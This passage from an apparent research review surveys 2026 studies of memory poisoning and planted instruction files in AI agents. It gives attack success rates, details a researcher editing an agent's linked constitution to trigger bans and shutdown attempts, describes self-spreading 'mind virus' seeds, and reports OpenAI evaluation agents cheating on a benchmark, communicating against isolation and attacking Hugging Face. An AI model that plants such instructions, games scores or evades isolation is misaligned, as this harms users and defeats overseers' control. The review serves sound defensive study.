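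| Attack success (%) | Plain storage | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 43–72 | 6–31 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| MINJA | 6–45 | 11–26 | 1–3 | 3–14 |
| MemPoison | 92–99 | 89–90 | 77–83 | 91–95 |

The memory systems A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0 extract and rewrite information. The table supports the claim that this hinders the older attacks, but it doesn't fairly measure the effect on MINJA, which already did badly with plain storage, where nothing rewrites its text. With the medical agent, MINJA succeeded 6% of the time with plain storage and 11% with A-Mem. Much of the fall from the original 57–99% probably comes from the larger memory and the single poisoned entry, since MINJA was designed to fill a memory with many similar records.

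MemPoison is more realistic because the attacker no longer needs write access, but its need for a trigger offsets part of that gain. Somebody has to send the agent a request containing the trigger, and in these tests the same false claim without a trigger was never retrieved. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the trigger in a document that the victim asks the agent to summarise. This is possible, but the attacker then has to reach the victim twice. GhostWriter needs only an ordinary request on the right subject, such as a message to the colleague.

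Wang and colleagues also attacked Hermes, an open-source agent in public use, through its normal chat interface. They presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference, then asked related questions in a new session. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. With Claude, the agent stored the false preference in only 20% of attempts.

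The same Claude model had followed the poisoned entry 88% of the time in an earlier test, where it only answered questions and other software wrote the memory. The tests also differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison, but it suggests that a model may reject suspicious text when deciding what to save, yet follow similar text already in memory. In a team, the agent that writes to the memory may therefore matter more than the agents that read from it.

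### The same falsehood in different memories

Dash and colleagues compared Hermes with OpenClaw, another open-source agent, on MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases. Both agents used the GPT-OSS-120B model. The study's "attack success rate" measures only how often the false content reached the memory, so it corresponds to the storage rate in the other studies. A second figure gives the share of stored entries that affected a later session.

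| Average over attack types (%) | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| False content stored | 34.25 | 66.67 |
| Later session affected, if stored | 17.40 | 64.70 |

The chance that an attempt both gets stored and affects a later session is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. These figures come from multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the products.

Hermes saves to memory more freely than OpenClaw. False statements that look like ordinary facts, such as the one about re-entering passwords, got into Hermes's memory 64.5% of the time and into OpenClaw's 8.3% of the time. Hermes also puts its saved memory into the context at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the same habits that make an agent better at long tasks make it easier to poison. However, they tested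 only two agents, which is few for a general rule, and only one model, which is a serious limit because results on Hermes varied so much between models in the MemPoison study.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, kept the agent and its tasks the same and changed the memory system. Their benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks, and the agent starts each task with a fresh context plus whatever the memory supplies. The attacker adds one text to one tool result, normally in the first task, and does nothing more. The researchers then measure the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna:

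| Memory system | Stored (%) | Retrieved in later tasks (%) | Later tasks affected (%) | With a tuned text (%) | After a long history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 | 5.3 |

Whether a memory system stores an attacker's text is a poor predictor of later harm. Graphiti stored the text almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, because it saves whole episodes and returns short facts drawn from them. In one banking run, Graphiti held the attacker's exact words, but the facts it returned left them out. An engineer who searched that store would find a poisoned entry that had done no harm so far, though another query might still retrieve it.

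For the tuned text, another model repeatedly rewrote the attack using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs. The attack's success rate against Letta rose from 15.3% to 46.3% of later tasks, the highest of the five systems. Letta retrieved the tuned text only slightly more often, and most of the increase came from the agent following the text more often once it was retrieved. An operator who tests memory systems only with a crude attack could therefore choose the wrong design.

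The last column comes from runs in which the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. These runs also mixed four kinds of work, which itself lowers the figures, but retrieval and later effects fell in every system even compared with equally mixed runs without the history. Letta changed the most. Its retrieval fell from 55.7% to 7.9% of later tasks, and no later task was affected. Letta always keeps a small core memory in the context, and the researchers think the content already there may have kept the attacker's text out. The low percentages for the other systems still add up over a long run. With Memora, the attack affected 5.3% of later tasks but worked at least once in 45% of the runs.

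### Planting content for profit

All these results come from researchers attacking their own systems. For attacks outside research, *MemoryDojo* cites "Manipulating AI memory for profit", a post that Microsoft's Defender security team published in February 2026. Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. Dash and colleagues count the same post among real-world incidents. Neither study gives a figure for how often the practice occurs or succeeds.

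The nearest laboratory evidence is MINJA's shopping test, in which the attacker steers buyers from one product to another. The 77% and 99% success rates came from nearly empty memories, so they are weak evidence about an assistant that has accumulated many records. A commercial attacker may not need such rates, because a slight preference for one brand could pay off over many purchases, and any single buyer would struggle to notice it. Attacks by several companies might also interfere with each other. When Dong and colleagues attacked a memory already poisoned for another purpose, the second attack's success fell from 50.0% to 30.0% in one case and from 86.7% to 70.0% in another.

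### From one agent to a team

None of these experiments tested a team of agents. Dong and colleagues tested one agent whose memory serves many users. GhostWriter, MemPoison, MPBench and MemoryDojo also tested one agent at a time, and Dash and colleagues explicitly excluded memories that several users share. Wang and colleagues describe workplace assistants that serve a whole chat channel, where any member's message can affect the answers everyone gets, but didn't attack one.

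Storage and retrieval should work much the same way in a team. Similarity search does not change whether the memory serves ten users of one agent or ten agents, unless the software also checks who is asking. *MemoryDojo* comes closest to testing this. In some of its runs, one agent switches between office work, travel, banking and messaging while keeping a single memory, which resembles four specialist agents sharing one. In four of the five memory systems, text planted for one kind of work also took effect during another, though less often.

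A team also has more places where an outsider can get in. Take the 8.3% storage rate for false facts on OpenClaw, and suppose five agents with one shared memory each read one such document. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one false fact gets stored is

$$1-(1-0.083)^5\approx35\%$$

Agents that run on the same model will often make the same choice, so the real figure is probably lower. The figure still rises with each agent that reads outside material. The other agents then retrieve the entry without having seen the e-mail or web page it came from.

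An entry's influence is harder to predict. Agents with different roles and tools may react differently to it, and an agent that hasn't read it may object. But if they have all read it, they may agree, as the honest agents often did after an insider planted a claim in the team's record of past successes.

If the operator blocks the account of an attacker like the one in MINJA, every planted record stays in place. By then the records consist of ordinary questions and the agent's own reasoning, and nothing in the text shows who prompted them. If the system logged which account led to each record, the operator could remove all the attacker's records at once. Otherwise someone has to find them by reading, and the attacker can use a new account to plant more in the meantime.

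## Shared files and boards that carry instructions between agents

Some shared files tell agents what to do, including project rules, notes on how an agent should behave and lists of people to ban. An attacker who can write to one of these files can give agents new tasks. An agent that reads a false refund limit still works on the job its user gave it, and the false posts on Terrarium's scheduling boards could only spoil a task the team already had.

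### A constitution that a stranger could edit

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to break a group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, and each had an owner, its own virtual machine, an e-mail account and files that it kept between conversations. Each also shared a Discord chat server with people and, in most cases, other agents. In the tenth case, a researcher attacked Ash, an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The researcher didn't own Ash and had no administrative rights over it.

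The attack went as follows:

1. The researcher suggested that the two of them write a constitution, a set of rules for how Ash should manage the Discord server.
2. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document itself was on GitHub, where the researcher could still edit it.
3. The researcher added "holidays", days on which agents had to behave in a certain way, and a table of banned members with alleged offences.
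4. The researcher asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution. For the table, the researcher asked Ash to enforce the bans.
5. Ash read the new text and acted on it.

One holiday, the "Agents' Security Test Day", required Ash to get other agents to shut down. Ash sent a manipulative e-mail to an agent called Flux, but Shapira and colleagues describe this only as an attempt and don't report that any agent shut down. Ash did carry out bans, removing several people from the server, including one of the researchers. Another holiday allowed e-mails without permission, and Shapira and colleagues report that unauthorised e-mails were sent.

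Ash also gave the link to a third agent, Jarvis, and explained what the document was for. The constitution contained no instruction to do this, and no one on Discord had told Ash to. The incident shows how the instructions could reach another agent, but the study doesn't report that Jarvis saved the link or obeyed the rules.

The entry in Ash's memory was only a link, so searching the memory would not have revealed any harmful text. The linked document was also harmless on the day Ash saved it. The attacker could later change the instructions for every agent with the link in a single edit, then change them back before anyone looked.

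Rules are in one respect easier to remove when agents have a link to them rather than a copy. If the operator blocks the linked document, every agent that has only the link loses access to the rules at once, but an agent that has copied them into its own files still has them.

A single case can't show how often the attack works. Shapira and colleagues didn't record all their failed attempts, and the attacker had to prompt Ash at the right moment. In another of their tests, an agent refused to pass on instructions hidden in a fake system broadcast. The constitution may have worked because Ash had helped to write it, or because instructions presented as holidays look less suspicious than orders, but nobody varied either factor.

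In a different attack on Ash, someone posed as its owner in a Discord channel, and Ash noticed and refused to cooperate. The same person then opened a new private channel, where the earlier exchange was not in Ash's context, and Ash obeyed. An instruction in the memory file would have been available in both channels, which suggests that an agent can lose its distrust of an attacker more easily than it loses a planted instruction.

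### Private notes in a six-agent coding team

Ash passed on the link without being told to. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested text designed to make agents spread it. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads any agent that adopts it to pass it on to others.

The first experiment used six coding agents, each with 30 turns. Five were ordinary agents that took jobs from a common queue. The sixth, the seeded agent, had instructions to believe in an idea and spread it.

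| | Seeded agent | Other five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Send private messages | Yes | Yes |
| Read and write files in the shared workspace | No | Yes |
| Write notes in a file of its own | No | Yes |
| What the agent is told will survive its shutdown | Nothing stated | Its final notes |

Each agent kept private notes in its own file. No successor inherited them during this experiment, because the session ended and only a judge model read them. The notes were therefore scratchpads, and the team's shared state consisted of the job queue and the workspace files.

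Before the end, the software warned each ordinary agent that its context was about to disappear and asked it to write down what mattered to it. The judge then scored the notes from 0 to 3. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if its notes scored 3, meaning they clearly advocated the idea.

This measure depends on what an agent writes, which may differ from what it does. The ordinary agents had instructions to log "ideas from teammates", so they were likely to mention the idea even without being persuaded, though a mention alone shouldn't score 3. The measure also erred in the opposite direction, because DeepSeek V3.2 did not write to its notes in the runs about AI welfare. The researchers attribute this mainly to the model's limited ability.

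The experiments tested two fairly harmless ideas, the welfare of whales and of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. The harmless ideas generally spread on all the models tested. AI supremacy spread on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. If the seeded agent could message only one teammate, who then had to convince the rest, the ideas seldom spread beyond that teammate.

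The immunity may be partly due to how the researchers wrote the seeds. A model rewrote them over about nine generations and kept the versions that spread best, but it tested the harmful ones only on Gemini 3 Flash. An attacker who tuned the harmful seeds to GPT-5.4 instead might do better. The researchers did try tuning harmful seeds to Claude Haiku 4.5, but this always failed.

In one Gemini team, the agents abandoned their coding jobs, wrote manifestos into the workspace and altered a start-up script so that the slogan would reappear. Agents in the AI supremacy runs fairly often made changes meant to last, and in one of 20 trials an agent tried to send a web request on behalf of the cause. These shared files matter more for recovery than the private notes, because a new team in the same workspace would find them. Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't start a second team there, so the effect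 on later agents is unknown.

### Which file the instruction ends up in

A second experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues did continue past a shutdown. Two agents on separate machines exchanged messages, and the software then wiped their contexts. An infected agent started its next session with only its own files and met a new agent. The agents never shared files, so the infecting text could reach another agent only through messages.

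The file SOUL.md was added to the agent's standing instructions at the start of every session, but the agent had to open any other file itself. The researchers' messages asked the agent to perform an action, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, and to pass on copies of the message. Of the infected agents, 88% had the message in SOUL.md, and they infected the next agent 55% of the time. The other 12% had saved it elsewhere and infected the next agent only 17% of the time, mostly because they never tried to pass it on.

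The gap may also have another cause, because the agents chose where to save the text. A less convinced agent might have put the text in a minor file and also written it in a weaker form. Still, infected agents failed to raise the text in 68% of attempts when it was outside their standing instructions, compared with 23% when it was in SOUL.md, which suggests that automatic loading matters a great deal.

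The most effective countermeasure was a paragraph in SOUL.md warning of "mind viruses", patterns of thought that promote their own spread. It made agents almost immune, even to new messages the researchers evolved against it. Many warned agents also persuaded the infected agent to rewrite its own file. The researchers tested the warning only in this chain of pairs, so its effect in the coding team is unknown. The warning also describes text that includes instructions to replicate it. A false refund rule contains no such instructions, so the warning might do nothing against it.

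A model's resistance to one message also did not reliably predict its resistance to another. GPT-5.4 was immune to the AI supremacy message in the coding team but about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to the action messages in the chain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted both. When the researchers put the text in Sonnet's SOUL.md, Sonnet refused to follow it and warned the other agent.

### An instruction that outlasts a refusal

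Coding assistants in everyday use have similar files. Claude Code automatically loads a file called CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex loads one called AGENTS.md. These files may direct the agent to other files, such as a list of preferred software, and the agent reads those if it sees a reason to. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted harmful instructions in such files and gave the agents ordinary tasks.

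The researchers left open how an attacker would get the text into the files. In early trials, outside content did not easily make the agents overwrite these files, which suggests that they are harder to poison this way than the automatic memories in earlier experiments. But many people publish their instruction files, and a user who copies one adopts every rule in it.

One planted rule told the agent to add code that prints the user's private login key, another to install an old software package with known security holes, and the third to recommend a particular credit card. Each rule was in a different file, so differences between their results could also be due to the files. The first three columns show how often agents followed a rule in a single session, with ten trials each. The last column comes from separate runs of three sessions and shows how often the rule was still in the files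 at the end, averaged over the three rules.

| Model | Print the key (%) | Install the package (%) | Recommend the card (%) | Rule still in the files (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 100 | 10 | 86.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 73.3 |

Opus 4.7 never printed the key, but the rule remained in the file in all ten of its longer runs. It also rejected the credit-card rule every time. In the example Gadgil and colleagues give, it identified the rule as a likely attack, suggested deleting it and asked for the user's approval. That caution is reasonable, because an agent that freely deletes its owner's rules would also be dangerous. But if the user doesn't answer, the next agent reads the same file. If that agent runs on Haiku, the single-session results suggest it would follow the key rule about 80% of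 the time. Nobody tested this switch from Opus to Haiku, although Gadgil and colleagues note that a user close to a usage limit may switch to a weaker model.

The attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of whether a team has recovered. Opus had one of the lowest rates of the four models, but it left more poisoned entries in place than any other.

Haiku's longer runs show how a poisoned instruction can produce a derived entry. Haiku added the key-printing code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones. According to Gadgil and colleagues, it was less suspicious the second time because a program from the first session already contained that code. The increase is weak evidence, since there were only ten trials and the same first session produced a rate of 80% in the single-session test. Even if the increase isn't real, deleting the rule from CLAUDE.md doesn't remove code that is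 already in the project.

GPT-5.2 made a different mistake with the package rule. It almost never installed the package, but in the case the researchers describe, it told the user to install it and moved the rule from the preferences file to AGENTS.md, which every later session loads automatically. Both Codex models were better at removing the key rule. GPT-5.2 deleted it in every longer run and GPT-5.5 in eight of ten, and both wrote their own rules against exposing secrets.

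The order of the attacks also mattered. Opus installed the package in 70% of sessions when the package rule came first, but never after a session with the key rule. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 50% to 0%. The researchers suggest that a blatant attack makes the models more likely to treat other planted text as suspect. If they are right, an engineer who deletes only the blatant rule could make a subtler one more effective.

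These tests ran one agent at a time, but a coding team's agents normally share a project's instruction file, since every agent that opens the project loads it.

### Notes from colleagues in a shared workspace

An office agent reads files that many people can edit, and some contain instructions it is supposed to follow. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation. A single agent carries out a task in banking, law or consulting, in a workspace with 115 to 328 files, plus e-mail, chat and a calendar. The attacker is a colleague or collaborator who can create files there and wants the agent to leak information or do something else the user hasn't authorised.

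Twelve models each faced 180 attacks based on 15 tasks. In the simplest type, the attacker knows three or four keywords from the task and uses them to name a planted document, or puts the instruction in a message or calendar entry. In two other types, the user asks the agent to run a script without knowing that an attacker replaced or supplied it. Here are the results for four of the models and the average of all twelve:

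| Attack success (%) | Planted documents and messages | Replaced script | Supplied script | All attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 20 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 90 | 80 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 50 | 97 | 80 | 58 |
| Average of 12 models | 23 | 83 | 73 | 41 |

On average, the agents read the planted text in 89% of runs and acted on it in 23%. Most models could therefore read an instruction in a colleague's document without obeying it. They did much worse when the user had mentioned a script, because the user's request gave authority to the attacker's file. The exception was Opus 5, which often inspected an unfamiliar program before running it.

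Agents also judged instructions by where the information would go. Many refused to e-mail a secret outside the company but would put a passphrase in a shared folder or task details in a calendar entry, where an unauthorised colleague could read them. They seem to have treated this as normal office work. The agent itself then writes to shared state, and the leaked information stays there for anyone with access.

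In a comparison on two models, attacks that planted a new file with a suitable name succeeded 50% of the time on one model and 75% on the other. Attacks that inserted an instruction into a file the agent had opened in an earlier run succeeded at most 10% of the time. A defence that watches only for changes to trusted documents would miss the more effective attack.

A user would not necessarily notice an attack from the finished work. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average task score, 0.877 out of 1, but 33% of attacks on it succeeded. In some attacks, a background program changed files while the agent was working and restored them afterwards. An investigator opening the workspace later would see the original files, so recovery would depend on a record of past versions.

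Yang and colleagues ran each attack once per model, and zero successes in 30 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%. They also didn't let a second agent work in the same files, so the study measures whether an agent obeys shared notes but not how long the notes remain harmful.

### The message board that OpenAI's agents built

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test used a shared board to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents, not an outsider, set up the board and wrote its posts. They were supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI had not enabled communication between them, but the board carried goals, assignments and a false belief from one agent to another. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main driver of the incident was an internal research prototype that the company never intended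 to release.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the board. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit known software flaws. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for each other in an internal service that all of them used to install software.

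Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test posted over 70,000 messages and files to the main board, and about 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack.

At first, the agents mostly asked each other for help. Later posts mainly shared information and ideas, especially about cheating. Agents that started on 10 and 11 July could read what earlier ones had left, and some agents with identical tasks formed teams. Some risked their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. METR concludes that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, but there was no comparable run without a board to test this.

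One agent became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and many recipients delegated parts of their work to others. Investigators picked 30 agent runs at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. The agents developed common signals for pausing, vetoing, owning or stopping a piece of work. By the afternoon of 11 July, most agents using the board were taking part in the attack, and about 60% of the posts concerned it.

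Much of this effort was based on a mistaken belief about how the benchmark was scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a general way to produce the answers the benchmark required. But they had inferred from the benchmark's paper that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. The agent that started the board passed the belief on to the later coordinator in a file of research notes, and hundreds of agents then worked on getting around the check. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

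The false belief shows how a team can build a large amount of work on one unchecked claim, though it doesn't count as a poisoned entry because no attacker wrote it. Goals spread between agents in a similar way. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* reports that OpenAI listed "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four causes, along with cheating on the score, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication.

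The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the communication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to the conclusions. The large totals are therefore more reliable than the breakdown of posts by subject.

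Agents had been saving notes for each other in a repository since training runs in May, before the main board appeared, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to an improvised board but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

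By 6 July, after an outage earlier that month, OpenAI had cleared the board and fixed the software flaw that the agents had been exploiting. It believed the problem was solved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Two days later, the agents in the new test had a board again. OpenAI had deleted the old posts, but agents could still write to a service that other agents read, and the impossible tasks gave them a reason to use it.

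## How false entries fade, persist or multiply

A poisoned entry may become harmless without anyone deleting it, if agents recognise the error or if correct entries outnumber it. It may also multiply as agents write new entries that rely on it. Several experiments from 2026 track harmful or mistaken content after its author stops contributing.

### Preferences outlast some false facts

In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) studied information that stays attached to a name in an agent's software until somebody removes it. In the paper's example, one agent registers a date tool and sets it to the international format. A second agent calls the tool by the same name, expecting American dates, but gets international ones, and the log shows only a successful call.

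To test whether such content loses its effect, Wang planted it at the start of a conversation, continued with unrelated messages and then asked questions that would reveal it. The content was a false fact (such as Lyon being the capital of France), a preference (always recommend Python), a persona (a fixed sign-off, for example) or an instruction that overrides a rule. A separate model judged whether each answer followed the planted content. The table shows how many trials did so at the start and at the end:

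| Planted content | Llama-3.1-8B, turns 0 and 10 | Each of two Qwen2.5-coder models, turns 0 and 20 | GPT-4o-mini, turns 0 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 0/10, 0/10 | 0/5, 5/5 | 0/5, 0/5 |
| Preference | 10/10, 10/10 | 5/5, 5/5 | 5/5, 5/5 |
| Persona | 9/10, 1/10 | 5/5, 0/5 | 3/5, 5/5 |
| Instruction | 10/10, 10/10 | 0/5, 0/5 | 0/5, 5/5 |

Preferences persisted on all four models, and instructions persisted wherever a model adopted them. Wang's conference slides state that factual errors correct themselves, but the paper no longer claims this in general. Llama and GPT-4o-mini rejected the false fact, while both Qwen models adopted it later and still repeated it at turn 20. The samples are so small that even five out of five is compatible with a true rate of 57%.

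Wang suggests that a model can check a claim about France against what it learned in training, but has nothing to check a preference against. If so, many false facts in a team's memory should be as hard to check as preferences. No model learns a particular company's refund limit in training, so agents are unlikely to correct a false limit without outside help.

The 20-turn test covered twelve combinations of model and content. In three of them (the paper reports four), the planted content had no effect at first and full effect by the end. An engineer who tests an agent only once, right after finding a suspicious entry, could therefore wrongly conclude that the entry is harmless.

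These were single conversations, so they show how long a model keeps following planted content within one session, but not whether a search would still retrieve it from a store weeks later.

### Growth along a chain of four agents

Wang also passed tasks along a chain of four agents, a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini with different instructions and separate contexts, and only the planner received the planted content. Wang ran the chain 100 times with no checks and 100 times with each of two kinds of check at every handover.

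| Agent, with no checks | Runs with contaminated output (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Planner | 40 |
| Executor | 47 |
| Specialist | 72 |
| Validator | 75 |

The final output was contaminated in 75% of runs, and on average 2.34 of the four agents showed the planted content. At least one agent showed it in 78 runs. The planner showed it in 40 of these, and in 39 of those 40 all the later agents showed it too. In the other 38 runs the content first appeared after the planner, so an operator who inspected only the planner's output would have missed about half the affected runs. The planner's output may often have looked clean because a plan can pass on an instruction without following it.

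These rates are less certain than 100 runs suggest, because the runs repeat five scenarios with minor variations. The slides instead give a rise from 25% to 75% over five agents. The paper's figures are better to use because Wang has released the data for each run.

One check compared each agent's output with trusted references from before the injection. It reduced contamination of the final output to 0%, although at least one agent still showed the planted content in 60% of runs. A working team rarely has such references, and Wang treats this result as an upper limit. The other check looked for unusual behaviour and reduced final contamination to 4%.

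### Checking in a clean context

A team without trusted references can ask a model to check its own answer. Wang first tried this in the same context, where the model could still read the planted content. The share of contaminated answers stayed at 75% on GPT-4o-mini and rose from 70% to 80% on Claude Sonnet 4. It fell from 100% to 80% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 100% to 55% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The increase on Sonnet 4 was two runs out of 20, which is weak evidence that self-checking does harm, but self-checking did not reliably help.

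In a separate experiment, a new call to the model checked the answer without seeing the contaminated context. This reduced contamination in all eight models, by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. GPT-4o-mini was the only model in both experiments, and the check cut its contamination rate from 50% to 25%.

A model that still has "always recommend Python" in its context will tend to approve an answer that recommends Python. A fresh call doesn't have that instruction, but it can only compare the answer with what the model learned in training. Wang found that checking with a fresh call worked best on false facts and less well on preferences.

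In a team with shared memory, a new agent doesn't have a clean context if the software loads the same records for it, as it did for the honest agents in Ahn and Chang's debates.

### A store that fills with its own answers

Agents also write entries, and later agents read those. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, reduced this process to a loop in which an agent retrieves some entries, answers a question from them and appends its answer to the store. Four quantities describe the loop:

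- *n* is the number of entries in the store, which starts at 10 and grows by one at each step.
- *k* is the number of entries the agent retrieves, here 8, chosen at random.
- *f* is the share of entries that are false.
- γ(φ), the copy function, is the probability that the agent gives a false answer when a share φ of the retrieved entries is false.

All the entries concern one figure about an invented company, so the agent can't know the answer from training. The false value differs from the true one by a single digit. After the start, nobody adds entries from outside or deletes any, so the store holds 160 entries after 150 steps.

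The next table shows two runs with Gemma-3-27B. Each started with nine false entries and one true one, and in each the agent first retrieved seven of the false entries and the true one.

| Entries in store | Run that recovered: new entry | False share | Run that didn't: new entry | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | | 9/10 = 0.90 | | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 11 | True | 9/11 = 0.82 | False | 10/11 = 0.91 |
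| 12 | True | 9/12 = 0.75 | False | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| 13 | False | 10/13 = 0.77 | False | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| 14 | True | 10/14 = 0.71 | False | 13/14 = 0.93 |
| 160 | | 11/160 = 0.07 | | 159/160 = 0.99 |

The two runs diverge at the first answer. After a true answer, the next eight retrieved entries contain about 6.5 false ones on average (8 × 9/11), compared with 7.3 after a false answer (8 × 10/11). The difference is small, but it tends to grow because an agent that reads fewer false entries is less likely to write another. At the end of the second run, the one true entry is still in the store, but a random selection of eight entries would include it only 5% of the time.

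Stores that start with the same mix of true and false entries can therefore end up almost entirely true or almost entirely false. In 220 runs that began with 90% false entries, 173 ended with more than half their entries false, 39 with less than a third false, and eight in between. Hardly any of these stores ended near the average false share.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the model with a rule that wrote a false entry with a fixed probability, regardless of what was in the store. At a probability of 30%, the store should end about 34% false ((9 + 45)/160), and many of these runs ended in the middle. The split into two outcomes therefore depends on agents copying a falsehood more readily when they retrieve more copies of it.

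More capable models weren't safer. All 20 stores written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended up mostly false. Across the frontier models, 85% of stores did, although Chen and colleagues had predicted fewer than half.

### One false entry among many

An attacker may manage to store only one false entry, so it matters whether a rare falsehood grows. If *f* is small, the chance that the agent retrieves exactly one false entry is about *kf*. If it copies a lone false entry with probability *c*, and never invents the falsehood unprompted, the chance that its next entry is false is about *kfc*. On average, the false share grows when

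$$kfc>f,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad c>\frac{1}{k}$$

With *k* = 8, the threshold of 1/*k* is 12.5%. An agent that follows a lone false entry 20% of the time would therefore let it spread on average, even though it answers correctly the other 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues use the same threshold, and comparing the measured copying rate with it correctly predicted the direction of drift in 353 of 360 runs on real facts.

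In those runs the agents answered questions about 36 real facts, and the false answer was another real capital. When every retrieved entry gave the same false answer, the models copied it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Knowledge from training therefore offers some protection, as in Wang's experiment.

### Why the first entries matter most

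Let *g* be the probability that the next entry is false. The expected change in the false share is

$$E[\Delta f]=\frac{nf+g}{n+1}-f=\frac{g-f}{n+1}$$

With *f* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.7, one step lowers the share by about 0.018 in a store of 10 entries and by 0.0013 in a store of 150. The same tendency to correct errors has less effect as the store grows.

Chen and colleagues could predict the outcome of 12 out of 15 runs after two steps, and their predictions were no better after 30. The formula still allows large changes after two steps, and they acknowledge that they can't derive why the outcome is settled so early. Four of the five models they studied most closely tended on average to reduce the false share from its starting level, yet most of those models' stores ended up mostly false.

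Early corrections also worked better than late ones. Chen and colleagues forced the same number of entries to be true at different points in the run. The store ended up mostly false in 20% of runs when these entries came first, 33% when they were spread evenly, 40% when they came last and 47% when there were none. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but a repeat with 220 runs per arrangement gave the same order.

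Adding ten true entries to the initial store would reduce the false share from 90% to 45% (9/20). Adding them to the store that ended with 159 false entries would reduce it only from 99% to 94% (159/170). Deleting the nine original falsehoods from that later store instead would leave 150 of 151 entries false, so repair also has to deal with derived entries.

One test question can't reliably show that a store is free of false entries or that it has lost the true ones. In stores where Chen and colleagues made 90% of the entries false, four models gave the true answer 13% to 23% of the time on a single attempt. When the researchers repeated the retrieval eight times, the true answer appeared at least once for 63% to 75% of the questions.

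The loop leaves out much of what real memory systems do. It retrieves entries at random. When Chen and colleagues used similarity search instead, the share of stores that ended up mostly false fell by 50 percentage points if one entry in ten was false at the start, but rose by 7 points if nine in ten were. A system that deletes or merges entries could also lose the true ones. The experiment had one agent, but the arithmetic would be the same for a team whose agents all write to one store and copy at similar rates. In Ahn and Chang's experiment, the answer key prevented such a loop.

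### Summaries that pass the filter

Many systems store summaries instead of individual answers. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examines hostility rather than falsehoods, which makes it possible to measure the harmful content that a detector misses in a summary.

The study simulated 200 pairs of online discussions among GPT-4o-mini agents. The first agent to reply had instructions to be hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. The later agents had the same neutral instructions in both, and each read a running summary of the discussion and the message it was answering. A standard detector scored every text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the alarm threshold.

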